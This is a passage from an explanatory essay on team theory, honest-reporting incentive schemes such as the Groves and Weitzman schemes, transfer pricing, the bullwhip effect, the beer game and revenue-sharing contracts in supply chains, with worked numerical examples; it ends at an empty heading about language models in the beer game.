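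Sanders also questioned whether the true optimum is always worth finding. A plant that expects to make $10,000 a year should not buy a computer that costs far more than that to perfect its plan. By this standard, the slaughterhouse might reasonably prefer a quick plan to the best one, but 75 per cent of the possible profit is a poor result when it can solve the whole problem directly. (Both simulations also assumed that departments report honestly.)

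### Teams without time to talk

In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), Jacob Marschak studied decisions that a member of a group may have to make before he can ask the others, as when a salesman has a customer on the telephone. He defined a team as a group whose members have the same aim but may have different information. They can agree beforehand on what each member will do for each thing he might learn.

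For example, two salesmen sell the output of one factory. Each receives one offer a day, which is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4, regardless of what the other receives. Filling one order costs the factory 2, but a second requires overtime and costs 8.

| Rule | Average daily profit |
|---|---|
| Both accept every offer | 4 |
| One accepts every offer, the other only offers of 10 | 6 |
| Both accept only offers of 10 | 6.5 |
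| They compare offers before deciding | 7 |

If the salesmen cannot communicate, they do best to accept only offers of 10. On a quarter of days both offers are worth 4, and they turn both down although the factory could fill one at a profit of 2. This costs them 0.5 a day on average. They have the same aim and have made no mistake, so the loss comes entirely from what each does not know. They should therefore pay no more than 0.5 a day for a way to compare offers.

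Marschak and Roy Radner developed this approach in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), in which an organization decides how much communication to pay for. A company might connect two departments that often need the same machine, but have other departments follow fixed rules if connecting them would cost more than their occasional conflicts.

### When no unit can improve the result alone

A team can search for good rules by letting one member at a time improve his own rule while the others keep theirs fixed. When no member can improve the team's result alone, the team has reached a person-by-person optimum, which may not be the best it can do. The parts plant and the assembly plant were at such an optimum when both kept the old design, since neither could raise the firm's profit by switching alone.

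Two units that exchange files in an old format can be stuck in the same way. The table shows the result for the team.

| | Unit two uses the old format | Unit two uses the new format |
|---|---|---|
| Unit one uses the old format | 5 | 0 |
| Unit one uses the new format | 0 | 10 |

Unit one should switch only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that unit two will switch too. No bonus based on the team's result would change this, since each unit already wants the highest total. A single message telling both to switch on Monday would be enough to coordinate them.

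Radner (1962), in *Team Decision Problems*, found conditions under which, if no member of a team can improve the result by changing only his own actions, no joint change can improve it either. The result must be a concave and differentiable function of the members' actions, whatever the circumstances turn out to be, and a technical condition must hold to keep the averages finite. "Concave" means that a compromise between two sets of actions does at least as well as the average of their results, and "differentiable" means that the result changes smoothly, without kinks. If no member can improve the result by a small change of his own, its slope is zero in every member's direction. A small joint change combines these separate changes, so the slope is zero in that direction too, and a concave function is at its maximum where its slope is zero in every direction.

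The file formats do not meet these conditions because the units cannot choose a compromise between the old format and the new one. Even when compromises are possible, a kink in the payoff can cause the same problem. Suppose one workshop makes left shoes and another makes right shoes, each shoe costs 1 to make, and a pair sells for 10. If both make 5, an extra left shoe loses 1 because no right shoe matches it. An extra pair would earn 8, but neither workshop can make one alone.

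Radner's result also requires that no member's choices be limited by what the others choose. The two units that share a resource supply of 6 do not meet this condition. If the first has 2 and the second has 4, they earn a total of 14. The first cannot take more until the second gives some up, and the second would lower the total by giving some up alone. Both want the total of 16, but to reach it they must change their shares together or have a centre reallocate the resource.

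### Actions that carry information

In many organizations, one unit's action affects what another unit sees. For example, a buyer who changes his usual order may reveal something about demand to the factory. Witsenhausen (1968) found in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* that this effect makes even a very simple team problem difficult.

His problem has two controllers. The first sees a number drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero and may change it, but the team incurs a penalty that rises with the square of the change. The second sees the new number with some random error and must estimate it. The team incurs a further penalty equal to the square of the second controller's mistake.

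Radner's result would apply to Witsenhausen's problem if neither controller's action affected what the other saw. Radner had shown that when uncertainty is normally distributed and costs are quadratic, the best rules are linear, so each member should respond in fixed proportion to what he observes. Witsenhausen proved that linear rules are not always best in his problem.

In a version that later researchers often used, the first number has a standard deviation of 5, the error in the second controller's reading has a standard deviation of 1, and a change of size u adds a penalty of 0.04u². The best linear rules give a total penalty of about 0.96, hardly less than if the first controller had done nothing. The total falls to about 0.40 if the first controller instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The second controller then only has to tell 5 from −5, and the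 reading error is rarely large enough to cause a mistake, so nearly all the remaining penalty comes from moving the number. Lee, Lau and Ho (2001) found a more elaborate rule that reduces the total to about 0.17.

The best pair of linear rules is a person-by-person optimum. If either controller uses his linear rule, the other can do no better than to use his own. They can therefore remain at a cost of 0.96 although 0.17 is possible. The better rules work only if the first controller puts effort into making the number easy to read and the second knows how to read it.

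### The difficulty of finding the best rules

A planner could try to avoid these traps by comparing every possible set of rules, but the number of rules grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose a unit chooses between two actions at each step and sees one of two signals between steps. Its rule must give an action for every sequence of signals it might have seen.

| Steps | Situations a rule must cover | Possible rules for one unit | Possible pairs of rules for two units |
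|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Bernstein and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied units that share one payoff and act over a limited number of steps, each with its own partial view. They proved that, even with two units, the problem is among the hardest in a class called nondeterministic exponential time. The time needed to solve the worst cases therefore grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Counting the possibilities would not have proved this, since a clever method may avoid checking them all.

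This result concerns worst cases and exact solutions, so many practical problems may be much easier. It applies to a planner who knows the whole problem in advance and only has to write the units' rules. The problem is still hard even if the two units' observations together reveal everything about the current situation. If the units could share those observations instantly and freely, they could act as a single decision-maker with a full view, and standard methods would find the best plan in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

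## Getting divisions to report truthfully, 1973 to 1999

Planning procedures like Dantzig and Wolfe's need honest reports from the divisions. But a manager who wants the best result for his own division often has a reason to misreport, because the centre uses his report to decide what the division gets.

In the earlier example of two divisions that share 6 units of a resource, the best plan gives only 2 units to the weaker division, which earns 2 per unit. If the centre charges nothing for the resource and relies on the managers' figures, the weaker division's manager can claim to earn 4 per unit, more than the other division's 3. His division receives 4 units, the most it can use, which doubles its earnings to 8 but lowers the total for both divisions from 16 to 14.

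A division is also tempted to misreport when its report sets a price. If the selling division in the double-markup example has to pay the cost the supplier reports, the supplier earns the most by reporting 12 instead of 4, and the firm earns 48 instead of 64.

Division managers have a reason to lie to head office when telling the truth would mean giving up something they want, such as a larger bonus or an easier job. Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982), in *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, complained that much of the recent research on the subject had assumed managers who don't care how much their divisions receive. Head office could simply ask such managers for the information it needs, because they would have no reason to lie.

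### Paying for accurate forecasts

In 1971 the Soviet Union began to introduce a bonus scheme that let factories choose their own targets. Weitzman (1976), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, explained that the older schemes had failed because they tempted managers to forecast low output, as budget targets do. Planners could have removed this temptation by dropping targets and paying for output alone, but they needed to know in advance what each factory would produce. A shortage of an intermediate good could be disastrous for the factories that used it, and any surplus was almost worthless.

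The new scheme had three stages.

1. The planners announce a tentative target T, a bonus B for meeting it, and three rates, a, b and c.
2. The manager chooses his own forecast F, which changes the planned bonus to B + b(F − T).
3. Once actual output Y is known, the manager gains a for each unit above his forecast or loses c for each unit below it.

His final bonus is therefore

B + b(F − T) + a(Y − F) if Y is at least F, and

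B + b(F − T) − c(F − Y) if Y is less than F.

The scheme works if a is less than b and b is less than c. Soviet rules required a to be at least 30 per cent below b and c to be at least 30 per cent above b.

Suppose a sales manager knows that he can sell 110 units. The tentative target is 100, the bonus for meeting it is 100, and the three rates are 7, 10 and 13.

| Forecast | Planned bonus | Adjustment for actual sales of 110 | Final bonus |
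|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 50 | +105 | 155 |
| 100 | 100 | +70 | 170 |
| 110 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 120 | 300 | −130 | 170 |

He earns 10 for each sale he has forecast and only 7 for each one he has not. If he forecasts a sale he cannot make, he gains 10 for the forecast and loses 13 for the shortfall. He therefore does best to forecast exactly 110.

If he is unsure of his sales, he has to balance these two losses. Raising the forecast by one unit gains him b − a if sales turn out to reach it and costs him c − b if they do not. He should raise it until the chance of reaching it falls to

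(c − b) / (c − a).

With rates a, b and c of 7, 10 and 13, the manager forecasts a figure that he is as likely to beat as to miss. If the centre raises the penalty, c, from 13 to 19, he chooses a lower forecast that he has a 75 per cent chance of reaching. Weitzman recommended setting b to the value of a unit promised in advance, a to the value of an unexpected unit, and c to the cost of falling one unit short. The penalty should be high for raw materials, because a shortage of them can hold up many other factories. Managers who dislike risk will forecast less than the formula suggests.

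The scheme is weaker if this year's result becomes next year's target. Suppose the sales manager stays for three years, always forecasts correctly, and starts each later year with the previous year's sales as his tentative target. If he sells 110 every year, he earns bonuses of 200, 100 and 100. If he sells 100 in the first two years and 110 in the third, he earns 100, 100 and 200. He gets 400 either way, so he has no reason to make the 20 extra sales in the first two years if they take any effort. Over n years his bonuses add up to

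nB + b(Yₙ − T₁),

where T₁ is the first year's target and Yₙ is the last year's output. Apart from the advantage of receiving money sooner, only his final year's sales matter.

Soviet planners were supposed to limit this ratchet effect by fixing all targets and rates for five years at a time. Weitzman noted that they had sometimes adjusted earlier bonus schemes after the fact, and he thought it was too soon to judge the new one. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides that the new scheme did not work, because planners raised targets after good results.

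Weitzman's formula also assumes that a manager's forecast does not affect what his division can produce. If head office gives more capital to divisions with higher forecasts, a manager who exaggerates gets more capital, which raises his output and his bonus. The other divisions' losses do not reduce his bonus. *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* (Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, 2006) points out that schemes of this type do not ensure honest reports when divisions compete for the same resource.

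### The Groves scheme

In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) looked for pay rules that would lead managers of semi-autonomous units to report accurately and act as a team. In *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, Groves and Loeb (1979) applied the idea to companies whose head offices need information from divisions to set prices, budgets and research spending.

Suppose head office can pay 10 for a market-research service that both its northern and southern divisions would use. The service is worth 7 to the northern division and 5 to the southern, so buying it creates a surplus of 2. Each manager knows only what it is worth to his own division. Head office asks each manager for that value and buys the service if the reported values total at least 10.

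If head office pays the whole bill, a manager will report a high value even for a service he hardly needs. If the divisions share the cost in proportion to their reports, managers are tempted to report too low a value. Honest reports would cost the northern division 5.83 and the southern 4.17. The northern manager could cut his share to 5 by reporting 5, and the southern manager could cut his to 3 by reporting 3. But if they both do this, the reports total 8, which is less than the cost of 10, and head office does not buy the service.

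A Groves scheme credits each division with its own value plus the other's reported value, minus the cost of 10. Let v be the northern division's true value, r its report and s the southern division's report. If head office buys the service, the northern division's result is

v + s − 10,

and otherwise its result is zero. The northern manager therefore wants head office to buy the service only if v + s is at least 10. Head office buys it if r + s is at least 10. By reporting r = v, he makes head office do what he wants in every case, whatever the southern manager reports.

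For example, if the southern manager reports 5, the northern division gains 2 from the purchase, and an honest report of 7 secures it. If the southern manager reports 2, the purchase would give the northern division a result of 7 + 2 − 10, or −1. Honest reporting then prevents the purchase, while a report of 8 would bring it about and cost the northern division 1. The same reasoning applies to the southern manager. (Designers of software agents later used a closely related payment, the difference reward.)

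Getting honest reports costs head office money. The scheme credits each division with 2, for a total of 4, although the service creates a surplus of only 2. The northern division pays 5 for a service worth 7, and the southern division pays 3 for a service worth 5. Head office collects 8, pays the supplier 10 and covers the remaining 2.

Head office can reduce the payments without affecting the divisions' incentive to report truthfully by subtracting from each payment a sum that the division's own report cannot influence. Subtracting 1 from each division would make the accounts balance in this case. But if the service were worth 9 and 8, the surplus would be 7 and the divisions would still receive a total of 12. If it were worth 4 and 5, head office would not buy it but would still charge each division 1. A company could pay managers a small percentage of these results to keep the cash cost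 low.

Managers can also exploit the scheme by exaggerating together. If the southern manager reports 8 instead of 5, the northern division's result rises from 2 to 5. If the northern manager also exaggerates, reporting 10, the southern division's result rises to 5 as well. Their results then total 10, although the service's real surplus is 2. Neither manager loses anything by exaggerating, because head office would have bought the service anyway.

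Exaggeration can also lead to a bad purchase. Suppose the service is worth only 4 to one division and 5 to the other, so the company would lose 1 by buying it. If the divisions report 7 and 8, head office buys it and credits each division with 2.

Managers' reluctance to exert effort raises a further difficulty. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* (Cohen and Loeb, 1984) shows that, without uncertainty, a reinterpreted Groves scheme can still give each manager a way of reporting that is best whatever the other managers do. Head office then in effect treats the managers' effort as a cost to the firm. Later theorists found that the scheme is no longer the best choice when a firm must motivate effort as well as obtain information.

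### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory experiment, Waller and Bishop (1990) compared a Groves scheme with paying managers on their own division's profit. According to Arnold and colleagues, participants under the Groves scheme reported honestly 48 per cent of the time, overstated 33 per cent and understated 19 per cent. They reported more honestly than participants paid on division profit, but much less honestly than the theory predicts. Waller and Bishop attributed part of the gap to the difficulty of understanding the scheme. The understatements support this explanation, since a manager gains nothing from understating and makes the other manager worse off.

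Later experiments also found more honesty under the Groves scheme than under most of the alternatives, including Weitzman's. But the alternatives were not suited to divisions that compete for one resource, so Arnold and colleagues tested the Groves scheme against profit sharing, in which each manager receives a percentage of the whole firm's actual profit.

Under profit sharing, each of two managers should report honestly if he expects the other to. If he expects the other to exaggerate, he should exaggerate equally, so that head office still divides the resource correctly. Many pairs of false reports are therefore as good as the truth, for the managers and for the firm. The danger is that the managers exaggerate by different amounts.

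The experiment had 198 participants, students and employees of a German technical university. Each managed a division, knew its productivity and reported a productivity figure to a computer that acted as head office. The computer divided 120 units of a resource between two divisions and gave more to the one that reported the higher productivity. After 12 practice rounds, participants played 10 rounds for money with the same anonymous partner. Some pairs could chat online before reporting but could not make binding agreements.

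The payments under the Groves scheme gave participants a reason to collude. If both divisions had a productivity of 1.8, each participant earned 8.4 points when both were honest and 10.2 when both claimed 2.1. But someone who told the truth while his partner claimed 2.1 earned 10.8, so in theory agreements to exaggerate should have broken down.

In fact, participants kept more than 95 per cent of their agreements, even in the last rounds. Without chat, 44 per cent of reports under the Groves scheme were honest, close to Waller and Bishop's figure. With chat, only 21.5 per cent were honest, and the average exaggeration more than tripled. In another version with chat, the experimenters audited one participant in ten each round and took away all his points for the round if he had lied. This increased honest reporting, but pairs that agreed to exaggerate still kept their agreements over 94 per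 cent of the time.

Chat had the opposite effect under profit sharing. It raised the share of rounds in which a pair's reports fitted together from 30 to 75 per cent. With both chat and profit sharing, head office came closest to what it would have earned with honest reports, and significantly closer than under any version of the Groves scheme.

These results are strong evidence against using the Groves scheme among colleagues who can talk to each other, and Arnold and colleagues report that companies do not use it to pay managers. The results are a less certain guide to profit sharing in practice, because the experiment had only two divisions and required no effort from the managers. In a company with 20 equal divisions, a manager who raises his own division's profit by 20 per cent raises total profit by only 1 per cent, and if his pay depends on total profit, he is rewarded only for that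 1 per cent.

### A choice of prices

Harris and colleagues found that head office can allocate a resource without basing payments on other divisions' reports. It announces a schedule of transfer prices, and each division chooses one. That price determines how much of the resource the division gets, and the manager receives a fixed salary minus the cost of that amount. This scheme is best if head office can produce as much of the resource as the divisions might need. If capacity may run short, the best scheme is similar but more complicated.

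A choice of prices can reveal what a manager knows. In a made-up example, two managers can use a resource to save themselves effort, and head office offers 4 units at a price of 2 each or 1 unit at a price of 1.

| | Value of 4 units | Gain after paying 8 | Value of 1 unit | Gain after paying 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager with a great need | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Manager with a small need | 6 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

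The manager with a large need chooses 4 units, and the one with a small need chooses 1. Each reveals his need by acting in his own interest, and neither has to trust the other.

Head office also gives up revenue to get this information. If it knew which manager had a great need, it could charge him up to 12 for the 4 units. Since it does not know, it can charge him at most 9, because at any higher price he would gain more by taking the single unit. It could charge him more if it withdrew the offer of a single unit, but then the other manager would get nothing.

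### Limits on bargaining

Head office could also let the divisions negotiate the price. Two managers who know each other's costs and revenues can agree on the quantity that maximizes their joint profit and then argue about how to share it. If each knows only his own figures, the supplier has a reason to overstate his cost and the buyer to understate what the goods are worth to him. They may then fail to make a deal that would have benefited both.

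Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. They considered a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for the goods and cannot be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. If both are free to walk away and no one else adds money, no procedure leads to a trade in every case where the goods are worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

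Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Even under the best possible procedure, the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25, so they lose about 16 per cent of the total possible gains from trade.

Divisions of one firm are better placed than independent firms because head office can relax either condition, by adding money, as it does under the Groves scheme, or by forbidding a division to refuse a deal. If head office adds no money and lets its divisions negotiate freely, they face the same limit as independent firms.

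### Investing before the price is settled

Bargaining causes a different problem when a division must spend money before it negotiates. In *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing*, Baldenius, Reichelstein and Sahay (1999) studied two divisions that know each other's figures by the time they trade but cannot sign a contract beforehand. Under negotiation, the divisions trade the right quantity and split the gain. But a division that invests bears the whole cost and gets only part of the return, so it invests too little, which economists call a hold-up problem.

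Under cost-based pricing, the buyer decides how much to order at the unit cost the supplier reports. If no one can check the report, the double markup returns.

The two divisions with a component cost of 4 and a selling price of 20 − q illustrate both systems. Suppose the supplier can invest to lower its cost to 3, or the selling division can invest to raise the price customers will pay by 1. Either investment would raise the firm's profit from 64 to 72.25, a gain of 8.25. The table shows how much of that gain goes to the division that invests.

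| Investment | Negotiation with an equal split | Supplier reports any cost it likes | Price equals true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier lowers its cost by 1 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 0 |
| Selling division raises its price by 1 | 4.13 | 2.06 | 8.25 |

Either investment is worthwhile for the firm if it costs 6. The supplier will not make its investment under any of the three systems, and the selling division will make its own only if the transfer price equals the supplier's true cost.

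When the supplier can report any cost, it gains as much from its own investment as it would under negotiation, because it keeps the whole saving on each component but supplies only half as many. Negotiation is better for the firm, since the divisions trade 8 components instead of 4. The selling division gains little from investing when the supplier reports the cost, because the supplier responds by raising its reported cost from 12 to 12.5.

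This suggests that head office should favour cost-based prices if the buyer's investments matter most and a controller can verify the supplier's costs. Otherwise negotiation usually does better in the model. Baldenius and colleagues found an exception when the shape of demand means that the supplier's monopoly price reduces trade very little. The supplier can then have a stronger reason to invest under cost-based pricing, and the firm may gain more from that investment than it loses from the reduced trade.

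A two-part price can help when only the supplier invests. The supplier charges its true cost for each component plus a lump sum equal to the whole gain from trade. The selling division then orders the right quantity, and the supplier keeps the full return on its investment. But the selling division would have no reason to invest.

Baldenius and colleagues argue for negotiation without counting the time managers spend haggling. Their argument also depends on each division knowing the other's figures, and they accept that divisions without this knowledge will generally lose some of the gains from trade.

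### Who should decide when talk is cheap

Many firms cannot tie pay to reports or commit to a fixed rule for acting on them, so their managers can lie without direct penalty. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) asked whether such a firm should let its divisions decide for themselves or have head office decide using their reports.

In their model, each division makes a decision that should suit its local conditions and also match the other division's decision. A multinational company, for instance, saves money by selling similar products everywhere but loses sales if the products do not suit local tastes. If d₁ and d₂ are the decisions and θ₁ describes local conditions in division one, that division's profit is a constant minus

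(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)².

The number δ measures how much coordination matters. Each manager knows only his own local conditions and weights his own division's profit by λ and the other's by 1 − λ. At λ = 1/2 he cares about both equally, and at λ = 1 he cares only about his own.

Managers exaggerate in both arrangements. A manager who reports to head office expects it to impose a compromise, so he claims that his local conditions are more unusual than they are. A manager who talks directly to the other manager exaggerates to bring the other's decision closer to his own. Listeners know this, so they believe only rough statements, such as that conditions are well above average. The table uses Alonso and colleagues' formulas, with λ = 0.6, to show how much a manager would like his listener to overestimate his local conditions.

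| Importance of coordination (δ) | When he reports to head office | When he talks to the other manager |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 30% |
| 5 | 18% | 21% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% |

Head office always gets better information than the managers give each other, but its advantage shrinks as coordination becomes more important. Head office then gives less weight to local conditions, so managers exaggerate more to it. The managers listen more to each other because a mismatch would hurt both. Under decentralization, each manager also knows his own conditions exactly when he decides.

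As a result, when λ is between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.61), decentralization is better however much coordination matters. At the upper limit, a manager cares about his own division's profit roughly one and a half times as much as about the other's. If managers favour their own divisions more strongly than this, head office should decide only when coordination is important enough, and decentralization is still better otherwise.

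Alonso and colleagues use this result to explain how General Motors could coordinate its divisions without giving them orders. In 1923 Alfred Sloan set up a General Technical Committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas. The business historian Alfred Chandler had argued that coordination requires a managerial hierarchy. In the model, this holds for firms whose managers care mostly about their own division's results. A company that pays managers mainly on divisional profit to make them work harder may therefore need a stronger head office to coordinate them.

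## Measured losses and contracts in supply chains, from 1958

A factory, a wholesaler and a shop with different owners have no head office to coordinate them. But their decisions are easier to study than those of a company's divisions, because each firm mainly chooses how much to order and how much stock to hold. Researchers can estimate the costs of holding stock and of shortages, calculate a good joint policy, and compare its total cost with that of the firms' separate decisions. The difference is the money the chain loses when the firms decide separately.

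### Order swings

In 1958 Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, described a simulated supply chain in which a small rise in retail sales caused much larger swings in factory output. Later writers called this the bullwhip effect.

A simple stock rule can make orders vary much more than sales. Suppose a shop sells 100 cases a week and keeps two weeks' sales in stock. If sales rise to 110, it needs 220 cases in stock instead of 200, so it orders 110 to replace what it sold and 20 more to build up its stock. A wholesaler with the same rule sees orders rise from 100 to 130 and raises its target stock from 200 to 260, so it orders 190. The next week the shop orders only 110, and the wholesaler cuts its own order to 70. A 10 per cent rise in sales has made the wholesaler's orders rise by 90 per cent and then fall to 30 per cent below their original level.

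Andrew Clark and Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that the stages of a supply chain can sometimes follow separate stock rules without raising the chain's total cost. In their basic case, goods move through the stages in a line, customers wait if stock runs out, and only the stage furthest from the customer may pay a fixed charge for placing an order. Each stage counts its own stock plus all stock further down the chain, less any unfilled customer orders. If a warehouse holds 20 cases, with 8 more on the way to the shop and 12 in the shop, its count is 40. Without fixed charges, the best policy is for each stage to order enough to raise this count to a target.

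The warehouse's count includes the shop's stock, so the shop's orders don't change the total, and the warehouse reacts only to what customers buy. If the targets stay the same, every stage orders exactly what customers bought, and the swings disappear.

Clark and Scarf's method calculates the targets one stage at a time, starting with the stage closest to the customer. Each later calculation includes a charge for the harm further down the chain when a stage cannot fill an order. The stages can then act separately because their criteria already include the external effect, but someone has to calculate the charge.

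### The beer game

MIT teachers developed the beer game to let students experience these swings. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how much to order from the next stage up, and the factory decides how much to brew. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50 and a case owed to a customer costs $1.00. Each player knows his own stock and, after a delay, his own customer's orders. Only the retailer sees what the public buys, and the players may not talk to each other.

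In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, published 1989), Sterman analysed 11 games played by students and executives. Consumer demand was 4 cases a week until it rose to 8 in week five and stayed there.

| | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 | $2,028 |
| Benchmark cost | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 | $204 |
| Average peak order (cases a week) | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 | – |

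The game was too complex for Sterman to calculate the true optimum, so his benchmark is the lowest cost he could reach by simulating a simple ordering rule with different settings. The players' loss compared with the true optimum was therefore at least as large as the table shows. The rule used only the information the players had, so their ignorance of each other's plans cannot explain the gap. With the best settings, the rule is little more than ordering whatever one's customer has just ordered.

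The players' main mistake was to forget goods that they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compared this with a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because he is still hungry. On average, the players took account of only about a third of these goods. One factory player ignored them completely. Every week before the first delivery arrived, he ordered about two-thirds of what he was short of. His orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and his stock later reached 69 cases, by which time his customer was ordering about 5 a week.

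Afterwards, most players blamed the public. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, they drew a large rise followed by a collapse. (He had discarded 37 other games because of bookkeeping errors, and these tended to be slightly more expensive, so the results flatter the players a little.)

### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

Each player put $1 into a pot that went to the team with the lowest total cost, so everyone on a team had a reason to keep its cost down. This made them a team in Marschak's sense, and most of their loss came from poor judgement. Firms in a real supply chain can also have good reasons of their own to order unevenly.

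Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang gave four such reasons in 1997. A firm may forecast demand from its customers' orders, as the wholesaler did above. It may order in large batches to save on delivery, or stock up when its supplier offers a discount. In a shortage, it may order more than it needs, hoping to get a larger share.

Suppose a supplier has 60 cases, two shops each need 40, and the supplier divides the cases in proportion to their orders. If both shops order 40, each gets 30. If one orders 80 instead, it gets the 40 it needs and the other gets 20. If both order 80, each gets 30 again, but the supplier sees a demand of 160 when the real demand is 80. Each shop has ordered sensibly for itself, but the supplier may now build far too much capacity.

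Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested whether the swings occur without operational causes like these. They ran a version of the beer game that removed the usual ones and told every player how likely each level of consumer demand was. Orders still swung more at each stage up the chain. In a second experiment, they let all the players see one another's stocks. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which reviews the experiment, this reduced the swings but did not remove them.

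The two kinds of loss need different remedies. A better contract will not help a manager who forgets what he has ordered, and training in stock control will not stop a shop from inflating its orders when it profits from doing so. The supplier in the example could remove that incentive by dividing scarce goods according to past sales.

### Competing stock policies

Researchers can isolate the loss from self-interest by assuming that every stage calculates perfectly. Cachon and Zipkin (1999) did this in *Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Policies in a Two-Stage Supply Chain* for a supplier and a retailer facing random demand. Each stage pays for its own stock and may also bear part of the penalty when customers have to wait. It chooses the stock target that minimizes its own cost, given the other's target. In one version of the model, the stages count only their own stock, and in the other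 they use Clark and Scarf's wider count.

The two firms nearly always choose targets that differ from the best joint ones. This competition raises total cost by a fraction of a per cent in some cases and by many times more in others. Cachon and Zipkin also found that simple payments between the firms, proportional to stocks and shortages, can lead them to the best policy.

A made-up case shows why the loss varies so much. Keeping a spare part costs 1 a week at the supplier's warehouse and 4 in the shop, where space is expensive, and the supplier can deliver it the same day. If neither keeps one, disappointed customers cost the shop 6 a week on average. The cheapest choice for the chain is to keep the part at the warehouse, at 1 a week. But the supplier loses nothing when customers are disappointed, so it keeps no part, and the shop keeps its own for 4 to avoid losing 6. Separate decisions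 therefore cost four times as much as joint ones. If the shop could store the part for 1.01, separate decisions would cost only 1 per cent more. The loss would disappear if the supplier bore more than 2 of the 6. The shop's share would then be less than the 4 it pays for storage, so it would not keep a part, and the supplier would keep one for 1 to avoid its own share.

*Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Management in a Two-Echelon Supply Chain* models customers who go elsewhere when they find no stock. If the supplier and the retailer decide separately, they always earn less in total than they would at the joint optimum.

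### Sharing revenue

Contracts can also remove the double markup. In the running example, a supplier with a cost of 4 charges 12 and the buyer takes 4 components. The supplier earns 32 and the buyer 16, for a total of 48 instead of a possible 64. In *Supply Chain Coordination with Revenue-Sharing Contracts*, Cachon and Lariviere (2005) analysed a contract in which the supplier charges a low price and takes a percentage of the buyer's revenue.

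Suppose the buyer keeps 40 per cent of its revenue and pays 1.6 per component, which is 40 per cent of the cost of making it. Its profit from q components is

0.4(20 − q)q − 1.6q = 0.4(16q − q²).

The buyer's profit is 40 per cent of the chain's total profit at every quantity, so the buyer chooses the quantity that is best for both firms, q = 8. Both then earn more than before. The buyer earns 25.6. The supplier loses 2.4 on each component, or 19.2 in all, but receives 57.6 of the buyer's revenue of 96, which leaves it with 38.4.

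| Buyer's share of revenue | Price per component | Quantity | Buyer's profit | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary sale) | 12 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 25% | 1 | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 8 | 25.6 | 38.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 32 | 32 |

Any share between 25 and 50 per cent makes both firms better off, and they can bargain over the share without affecting the quantity. The supplier does not need to know the buyer's demand. If customers become willing to pay 24 − q, under the same contract the buyer orders 10, which is again the best joint quantity. One contract can therefore serve many shops with different customers, as long as the shops have the same costs and do not compete.

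When the retail price is fixed and demand is uncertain, a supplier can get the same result as revenue sharing by buying back unsold goods. Suppose an item costs 4 to make and sells for 10. If the shop pays the supplier 1.6 per item and keeps 40 per cent of the revenue, it gains 2.4 on each item it sells and loses 1.6 on each one it does not. Its gains and losses are the same if it pays 7.6 per item and the supplier refunds 6 for each unsold one.

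### Video rental and the contract's limits

Video shops used to pay about $65 for a tape and collect about $3 per rental, so they had to rent out a tape 22 times before they made money on it. Since demand for a new film falls within weeks, shops bought too few copies, and customers complained. In 1998 the rental chain Blockbuster agreed to give its suppliers a share of its rental income, probably 30 to 45 per cent, in return for a price of about $8 per tape. Cachon and Lariviere calculate that if Blockbuster kept half the income, it would recover the price of a tape after about six rentals.

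Blockbuster's share of the rental market rose from 24 per cent in 1997 to 40 per cent in 2002, but some of those customers came from other shops, so the rise is a poor measure of the effect on the whole industry. Cachon and Lariviere cite a 2000 working paper in which the economist Julie Mortimer estimated that revenue sharing raised the industry's total profit by 7 per cent. She published a study of these contracts in 2008.

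That is a real gain, but much less than the third that the running example suggests. Competition between shops may be one reason. With a single retailer and the demand used here, an ordinary wholesale price achieves 75 per cent of the best possible profit. In Cachon and Lariviere's model with several retailers, it achieves over 85 per cent with three moderately competing shops and over 90 per cent with five, because competition limits the second markup. That leaves less lost profit for revenue sharing to recover.

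The supplier also has to check the shop's revenue, which may cost more than the contract gains. Video shops already tracked every tape by bar code, so their suppliers could do this cheaply. When shops compete on price as well as on quantity, each cuts its price to take customers from the others, and no single revenue share will make them all charge the price that is best for the chain.

Revenue sharing also gives the shop less reason to work at selling, so, like Holmström and Milgrom's bonuses, it can correct one decision while distorting another. Suppose a demonstration costs a shop 5 and brings in 10 in extra revenue from goods it already has. A shop that keeps all its revenue will give the demonstration, but one that keeps 40 per cent will not, because it would receive only 4. Cachon and Lariviere thought this mattered little in video rental, where customers choose from boxes on a shelf,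 but would matter when people buy cars or household appliances.

### Language models in the beer game

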